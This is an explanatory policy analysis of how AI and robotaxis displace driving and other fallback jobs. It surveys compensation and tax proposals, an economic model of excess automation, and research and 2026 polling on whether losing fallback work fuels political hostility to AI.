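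In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act. It would set up a federal trust fund, the AI Horizon Fund, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI. Supporters quoted in Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say the money would go to job training, national service jobs and stronger unemployment benefits. They include Teamsters president Sean O'Brien, whose union represents many truckers.

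Republicans and Democrats have also worked together on a more modest idea, collecting better data on how AI affects workers. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large employers to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. In July 2026 a bipartisan pair of senators was again calling for better data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

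The think tank Third Way has proposed bringing back wage insurance. Its *AI Disruption Plan* would give temporary federal payments to workers over a certain age who have to take a lower-paid job because of AI. Someone would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, investigators made that kind of decision about imports and approved only about 61 percent of petitions. They sometimes had to work out whether trade or automation had caused the layoffs. Offering wage insurance to all displaced workers over 50 would cost more, but nobody would have to prove why they lost their job.

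#### Taxing tokens or taxing rides

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several proposals to tax AI: a federal charge per token from the investor Mark Cuban, a 10 percent surcharge from Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo, and a 3 percent levy on revenue from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, included a token tax in a plan for a worker reinvestment fund. One argument for such taxes is that governments in rich countries collect about a third of the cost of employing a worker in tax, but much less when software does the same job.

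Dave Friedman objects to a tax on tokens because AI companies decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce what they owe without changing what they sell. Token prices have also been falling by a factor of about 200 a year. A charge of $1 on tokens that sell for $10 is a 10 percent tax, but if the price fell to 5 cents, the same charge would be 20 times the price. A tax on American providers would also give customers a reason to use foreign ones.

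These objections are much weaker for robotaxis, because rides take place on local streets, are easy to count, and can't be provided from abroad. Waymo's planned fleet could provide 3.4 million rides a week, so a charge of $1 per ride could raise about $177 million a year. Those rides represent the work of 34,000 to 43,000 full-time drivers. Paying each driver $10,000 would cost $340 million to $430 million, which the charge would cover in about two to two and a half years. It would take longer if the same work were spread among many more part-time drivers. Riders would probably pay much of the charge through higher fares.

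Massachusetts did something similar when ride-hailing was new. In 2016 it put a 20-cent fee on each ride and set aside 5 cents of it to help the taxi industry.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Public money for displaced workers could also help the companies that replace them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A company that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less at all the companies in the market. Each company therefore ignores most of the lost spending, and together they automate more than is good for their own profits.

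The table applies the model to seven firms that sell to the same customers. A worker earns $50,000 and AI does the same work for $15,000, so each replacement saves $35,000. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products. Fitting AI into the business costs little for the first job and more for each additional one, up to $50,000 for the last. The two columns differ only in the share of a displaced worker's old income that a new job or public payments replace.

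| | 30% of income replaced | 65% of income replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Income each displaced worker loses | $35,000 | $17,500 |
| Sales the seven firms lose | $17,500 | $8,750 |
| Part of that borne by the firm that automates | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| Share of jobs each firm automates | 65% | 67.5% |
| Share that would be best for the firms' joint profits | 35% | 52.5% |
| Excess automation | 30 points | 15 points |

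In general, the excess is λ(1 − η)w(1 − 1/N)/k, where w is the wage, λ the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products, η the share of lost income replaced, N the number of firms, and k the rate at which the cost of adding AI rises. In the table, replacing more of the lost income halves the excess. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas name wage insurance and retraining as ways to replace that income.

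Wage insurance leads firms to automate slightly more, because each layoff now reduces their sales by less. Excess automation still shrinks, because more automation has become harmless. A union that supported wage insurance in the hope of slowing down driverless trucks would therefore not get that result.

Only a tax on automation closes the gap completely in the model. The tax would have to be $15,000 per job replaced in the first column and $7,500 in the second. Unconditional cash doesn't change the gap, because people receive the same amount whether or not a firm automates, so it doesn't affect what a firm gains or loses by replacing one more worker. Voluntary agreements also fail, since each firm would do better by breaking them.

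Automating fallback jobs has the opposite effect of wage insurance. If displaced workers had no fallback jobs to take and the share of income replaced fell from 30 to 10 percent, the excess in the example would grow from 30 to 39 points. Automation in driving or retail could therefore make layoffs in other industries more harmful to the firms that make them.

The result depends heavily on what share of their income displaced workers spend on the products of the industry that displaced them. That share may be large for the economy as a whole, but it is tiny for a single industry. If ride-hailing drivers spent 2 percent of their income on rides, the lost sales in the first column would be $700 per displaced driver instead of $17,500, and the excess would nearly disappear. Lost sales would then give robotaxi companies almost no reason to care what happened to drivers. The argument applies best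 if AI displaces workers in many industries at once. In that case, the government could also make up some of the lost spending with tax cuts or lower interest rates, which the model leaves out.

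## Does losing the fallback turn people against AI?

Lost sales give robotaxi companies little reason to care what happens to drivers, but voters, unions and city councils can still keep driverless cars off the streets. Their willingness to do so may depend partly on fallback jobs. The argument has three steps:

1. People accept disruptive change when something protects them from its losses.
2. Fallback jobs are part of that protection.
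3. Automating those jobs therefore lowers support for AI, even among people who have not yet lost anything.

The evidence is strongest that fallback jobs protect laid-off workers. Those who could drive for Uber had less debt and missed fewer payments than similar workers who couldn't. People also notice when such work is threatened elsewhere. In New York State, tractor-trailer licenses became less common where residents had more Facebook friends near Waymo's cars. The evidence is much weaker that this protection makes people accept change, or that losing it turns them against the technology responsible.

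### Do protected people accept more change?

Dani Rodrik showed in 1998 that countries more open to trade tend to have larger governments. The pattern held for rich and poor countries, and it was strongest where import and export prices were most volatile. Rodrik argued that public spending insures people against the risks of trade. Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg argued the same year that small countries trade more because their home markets are small, and spend more per person because fewer taxpayers share the fixed costs of government. Even if Rodrik is right, the pattern doesn't show that protection makes people like openness.

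Yotam Margalit tested the link more directly in a 2011 study of American elections. Between 2000 and 2004, President George W. Bush lost votes where foreign competition had eliminated local jobs, but he lost fewer where the government had approved more of the affected workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance. This is the best evidence that helping displaced workers softens a political backlash, though it measures votes for a president rather than opinions about trade.

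Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) draw a similar lesson from history in *Political machinery*. English workers rioted against textile machines in 1779 and from 1811 to 1813, when new machinery was destroying skilled trades. The jobs they could fall back on were poor. In Northamptonshire, former cloth workers flooded the market for farm labor, which paid far less than weaving had. In twentieth-century America, machines also replaced telegraphers, telephone operators and longshoremen, but most workers could move into better-paid work, and there was no comparable revolt. However, most English workers in the earlier period also could not vote or legally form a union, so they had few peaceful ways to object.

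Survey findings differ on what threatened workers want. Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda found in 2019 that Europeans whose occupations were easier to automate were more supportive of redistribution. Aina Gallego and colleagues later asked Spanish workers about both compensation and limits on technology. Those worried about technology were no more supportive of compensation than others, but they did want the government to slow technological change.

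An American experiment by Rafael Di Tella and Rodrik supports the same conclusion. People read about a factory laying off its workers, then chose between no government action, payments to the workers and limits on imports. Support for import limits rose even when the story gave new technology as the cause of the layoffs. Support for payments rose only when the cause was bad management. In another experiment, Baobao Zhang found that telling Americans about the threat of automation did not change the policies they wanted.

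These results suggest that many threatened workers would rather keep their jobs than receive money for losing them. If so, wage insurance might replace much of a driver's lost income without improving the driver's opinion of robotaxis.

### How lost jobs changed votes

The most thorough evidence on politics comes from the China trade shock. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues applied the approach they had used to study jobs to elections. The table compares places at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure to Chinese imports.

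| Outcome | Difference in the more exposed place |
|---|---|
| Republican share of the presidential vote, change from 2000 to 2008 | +0.9 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, change from 2000 to 2016 | +1.0 points |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican to the House, change from 2002 to 2016 | +13 points |
| Chance of electing a liberal Democrat to the House, in counties without a non-Hispanic White majority, change from 2002 to 2016 | +21.5 points |

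Only the last result is clearly statistically significant. With its margin of error, the 13-point estimate ranges from about −2 to +28. Moderate Democrats lost the most. Republicans won more seats because they did better in close districts, though their share of the House vote barely changed. Autor and colleagues call the evidence strong but not definitive. They also acknowledge that a study of presidential elections from 1992 to 2008 by Yi Che and colleagues seems to show the opposite, with exposure to Chinese trade hurting Republican candidates.

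Representatives of these places, and perhaps their voters, turned against the cause of the losses. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found that members of Congress from exposed districts became more likely to support protectionist trade bills, whichever party held the seat. That is the closest parallel to a backlash against AI.

But Autor and colleagues think trade may have had an unusually strong political effect because its harm fell on particular towns and on an identifiable group of voters. New technology affected wealthy cities as well as factory towns. Fallback jobs exist nearly everywhere, so losing them might anger more people but produce less organized anger in any one place.

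#### Robots and the 2016 election

Frey and colleagues studied industrial robots in the years before Donald Trump's first victory. They measured each area's exposure by adding up the growth in robots per worker across industries, weighting each industry by its share of local jobs. They compared Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2016 with Mitt Romney's in 2012. The estimated link between robot exposure and the change in Republican vote share shrinks as they account for other differences between counties.

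| What the estimate accounts for | Extra Republican gain in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure, compared with one at the 25th |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.33 points |
| Local population, unemployment, industries, offshoring and Chinese imports | 0.82 points |
| The same, plus differences between states | 0.36 points |
| The same, with exposure predicted from each area's 1980 industries | 0.86 points |

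They prefer the estimate in the last row because an area's industries in 1980 are less likely to reflect recent local troubles. They also tried predicting exposure from the spread of robots in Europe. In the strictest version of that test, the margin of error was too wide to learn much from the result.

They calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan if exposure to robots had grown 10 percent less. If it had grown 95 percent less, she would also have won Wisconsin and, by a hundredth of a point, Pennsylvania, which would have given her the election. Autor and colleagues estimated that halving the trade shock would have flipped the same three states. Both calculations can be right because Trump won each state by less than 1 point, so almost anything that moved a point of the vote could have decided the election.

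#### Robots and the European radical right

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied individual voters in western Europe. They estimated how likely someone of each voter's age, sex, education and region was to have held each job before robots spread. They did this because a voter's current job is a poor measure of exposure to robots, since the voter may already have lost a better job to one. They then combined those probabilities with how easily each job could be automated and how quickly the country was adopting robots.

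Research from Bocconi University found that people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th. Average support for these parties was about 5 percent. Exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The result held after the researchers accounted for opposition to immigration and fear of losing social status.

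This study comes closest to measuring the loss of a fallback, because it counts jobs that a person might have held but doesn't. But it combines them with the person's most likely main job, so it can't show how much each matters. In *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig told PsyPost that voters' shift to the right had many causes, and he suspected that the decline of labor unions was one of them.

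None of these studies measured hostility to technology. Trump in 2016 and many radical-right parties in Europe campaigned mainly on trade and immigration, so a worker who had lost out to a robot could vote for them without blaming the robot. Automating fallback jobs could likewise change elections without making people more hostile to AI.

#### People who still have their jobs

Under this argument, opinion also shifts before people lose anything. In Norway, workers whose region and industry had adopted more robots were slightly more likely to fear that a machine would replace them, according to *Automation, workers’ skills and job satisfaction*. The fear made low-skilled workers less satisfied with jobs they still had.

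An analysis of European Union survey data, *Digital divide, skills and perceptions on digitalisation in the European Union*, gives a better clue about fallback jobs. Similar shares of people with little education (48.1 percent) and higher education (45.2 percent) thought a robot could do their own job. But 87.5 percent of people with little education thought that robots and AI took people's jobs in general, over 20 percentage points more than among those with higher education. We would expect this pattern if less-educated people relied more on being able to find other work, but it would also fit a general pessimism about technology.

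### American opinion in 2026

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that what worried him most about AI was that it would put people out of work, himself among them. He pictured "a train of self-driving trucks" running day and night (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

His remarks accompanied a poll of 2,140 adults in late September by AP-NORC, a research center that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it should be extremely or very important for the government to protect American workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Only about half rated innovation that highly. On AI, 23 percent had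 more confidence in Democrats, 21 percent in Republicans, and 39 percent in neither.

Other polls had similar results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 7 in 10 Americans thought AI would cut jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more people expected AI to have a negative effect on them and on society than a positive one.

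The polls don't show the greatest hostility to AI among men without degrees. We might expect that pattern if losing fallback jobs were a main cause of this mood, because these men hold most driving jobs. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that women, White voters, people over 65 and Democrats were especially likely to say AI was moving too fast, and it did not list education among the differences. Women hold few driving jobs but many of the office jobs most exposed to AI, so their concern may have more to do with losing a main job than a fallback.

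Party matters more, though how much more varies by poll. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The gap was only 5 points in a YouGov (2026) poll a few months earlier. College graduates lean Democratic, so the party gap is, if anything, evidence against the idea that workers without degrees are the most hostile to AI.

Opinion also changed little while robotaxis were spreading. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent of adults held that view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's figure seven months later. But the two polls worded the question differently, and most Americans still live in places without robotaxis.

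### AI and jobs in the midterms

AI was a prominent campaign issue in November 2026 but decided few votes. In the Associated Press's voter poll, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's top issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). In a survey by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, AI ranked last, with 1 percent saying it drove their vote (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But when Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers.

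Worry about jobs could still have influenced people who named the economy. But candidates who attacked the technology industry most often linked it to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found this pattern in ads about holding technology companies to account, which it counted in 136 federal and state governors' races, compared with just two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, so it has an interest in showing that the message works. The law firm WilmerHale noted that candidates of both parties also campaigned on job losses.

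Voters had the most direct say on data centers, the buildings that house the computers for AI. The side that wanted to limit them won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In Ohio, voters who opposed data centers in their own communities backed the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat, according to CBS News exit polls (2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) described opposition to data centers as a factor in several key races. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that AI decided people's votes only in some local contests. A data center that raises electricity bills affects everyone nearby at once, but people don't notice the loss of a fallback job until they need it.

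### Lawsuits, bans and human-driver rules

Opposition to driverless vehicles comes mostly from people who drive for a living. California's Department of Motor Vehicles lifted its ban on heavy autonomous vehicles in April 2026, and the Teamsters union's California branch sued the department in August. The suit claims that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 jobs in the state, according to Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs*. That is far more than Viscelli's and McKinsey's estimates would imply.

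The legal argument is narrower. California requires a detailed economic assessment of any regulation with an impact above $50 million in its first year, and the union says the department skipped it. Fifty million dollars is about what 850 truckers earn in a year, and only about 40 trucks nationwide were running with nobody aboard in mid-2026, so the state could argue that a first-year impact that large was unlikely. If the union wins, the department may have to produce the assessment, but it could then adopt the same rules again.

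The Teamsters went to court after failing to get a law. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a trained person in every heavy driverless truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. That year, Kentucky Governor Andy Beshear vetoed a bill allowing driverless vehicles, but legislators overrode the veto. The Kentucky law still required a licensed driver in the heaviest trucks until the summer of 2026.

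Cities and states in the Northeast have been less welcoming to robotaxis. Boston city councilors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would have required a human safety specialist in every autonomous vehicle and a study of the effects on workers. New York State law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan a month later because it lacked support in the legislature.

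London drivers began protesting before the robotaxi service opened. The App Drivers and Couriers Union declared a state of emergency over the possible loss of work for 100,000 drivers and demonstrated in the borough of Brent, according to Morning Star's *Concerns raised about congestion and job losses from rollout of robotaxis* (2026). Seb Dance, the deputy mayor for transport, also called the technology "unproven."

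In *Driverless cars could run us off the road*, Ali Haydor, a taxi driver and union activist, asked Jeraj, "where's our protection?" Haydor and Kola Olalekan, a union representative for Uber drivers, wanted help with training and finding new jobs, and support for drivers who stayed self-employed. Drivers were also struggling to decide whether to replace their cars when the old ones wore out. These drivers wanted compensation, whereas the worried workers in the Spanish survey mainly wanted to slow the technology.

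In Wuhan, a taxi company petitioned the authorities in 2024 to restrict Baidu's robotaxis, and the complaint spread widely online. Passengers had a reason to disagree, since a 10-kilometer ride cost 4 to 16 yuan by robotaxi and 18 to 30 yuan with a human driver, according to news reports. Baidu was losing money on the service, so the lower fares did not yet reflect lower costs.

The drivers in these disputes are protecting their current work. A clerk in Boston who might drive for Uber after a layoff has the same interest in the outcome but belongs to no drivers' union and has no reason to attend a council hearing. People who lose only a fallback may therefore say very little, even if they resent losing it.

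### What it would cost to keep the driver

A rule requiring a person in every vehicle would preserve some fallback jobs. The median shuttle driver or chauffeur earns $17.93 an hour, or $717 for a 40-hour week. If each worker covered 80 to 100 rides a week, the rule would add $7 to $9 to the cost of a ride. For the 20,000 cars that Waymo plans to run, it would cost about $1.3 to $1.6 billion a year and keep 34,000 to 43,000 full-time jobs. A public job guarantee could employ as many people for somewhat less in wages, and they could build houses or look after children instead of riding in self-driving cars.

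Few companies would pay for both the automation and the person, so the rule would often act as a ban. Riders would then lose any savings on fares and any improvement in safety. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, points out that robotaxi fleets could be safer partly because their cars are much newer than the average American car, which is over 12 years old. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

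If rides average five miles, the planned fleet would carry passengers about 880 million miles a year. At 2023 national crash rates, human drivers covering that distance would be in crashes that injured about 660 people and killed 11. Even if robotaxis only halved those numbers, keeping them off the road would mean about 330 more injuries and five or six more deaths a year. These estimates are rough because city driving differs from the national average, and including miles driven without passengers would raise the totals. Driverless trucks have a much shorter record, and Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles are far too few to show whether its trucks are safer.

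The case for banning robotaxis therefore depends heavily on how much gig work is worth as insurance. If cheaper rides made up for losing that work, as they might for the average household, the injuries robotaxis would prevent would be reason enough not to ban them. The calculation is different for an unemployed person without savings.

Fares may not fall as far as supporters hope because, as *Regulating Robotaxis* warns, one or a few companies could dominate the market. The article recommends open entry, transparent fares and a ban on contracts that lock customers in. It also argues that governments should act early, because rules become harder to impose once an industry is large and popular. By the same reasoning, a charge on each ride would be easier to introduce early. A $1 charge would cost riders much less than a rule requiring human drivers, would preserve any safety gains, and could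 help drivers for a few years, but it would not keep the job open for people who need it later.

A human-driver rule may not keep the job open to newcomers either. Waymo told Jeraj that the specialists in its test cars go through "rigorous training" and have previous driving experience. If a law created jobs like these, newly laid-off workers could not start them right away. A rule with an expiry date, like Kentucky's, would not preserve the fallback permanently, but it would give current drivers time to retire or retrain.

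### Other reasons for hostility

Several other explanations fit the polls at least as well as the loss of fallback jobs.

In a Politico poll, more people named higher electricity costs (29 percent) than job loss (21 percent) as their biggest concern as AI improves, and 24 percent named blackouts, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Support for a new data center nearby fell from 37 to 23 percent if it would add $5 to monthly energy bills, and to 12 percent if it would add $50.

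People also fear the technology itself. As many Americans want the government to prioritize human control of AI as want it to protect workers. Theusch, the truck driver, mentioned both driverless trucks and the film "Terminator." One person can hold both worries, which makes them hard to separate in a poll.

People distrusted technology companies before the current AI boom. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, traced voters' frustration partly to their experience with social media, Mills reported. He added that AI executives' own warnings about job losses had made people more anxious. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters a vaguer sense that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, rather than anger at one thing AI had done. Losing a fallback job could add to that feeling, but so could rising rent or a new phone that is hard to use.

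No poll or voting study described here isolates the effect of losing a fallback. To do so, researchers would have to compare people whose main jobs face the same risk but who differ in what they could fall back on. They could use Uber's limit on the age of cars, as Fos and colleagues did to study layoffs. They would ask people whose cars just qualify and people whose cars are just too old about AI, before and after robotaxis arrive, and do the same in cities without robotaxis. Lower fares, electricity bills and distrust of companies should affect both groups about equally. If the people who could have driven turned against AI more than the others, the most likely reason would be the loss of the fallback. The researchers would need to start soon, because they can no longer survey people beforehand in cities that Waymo has already entered.
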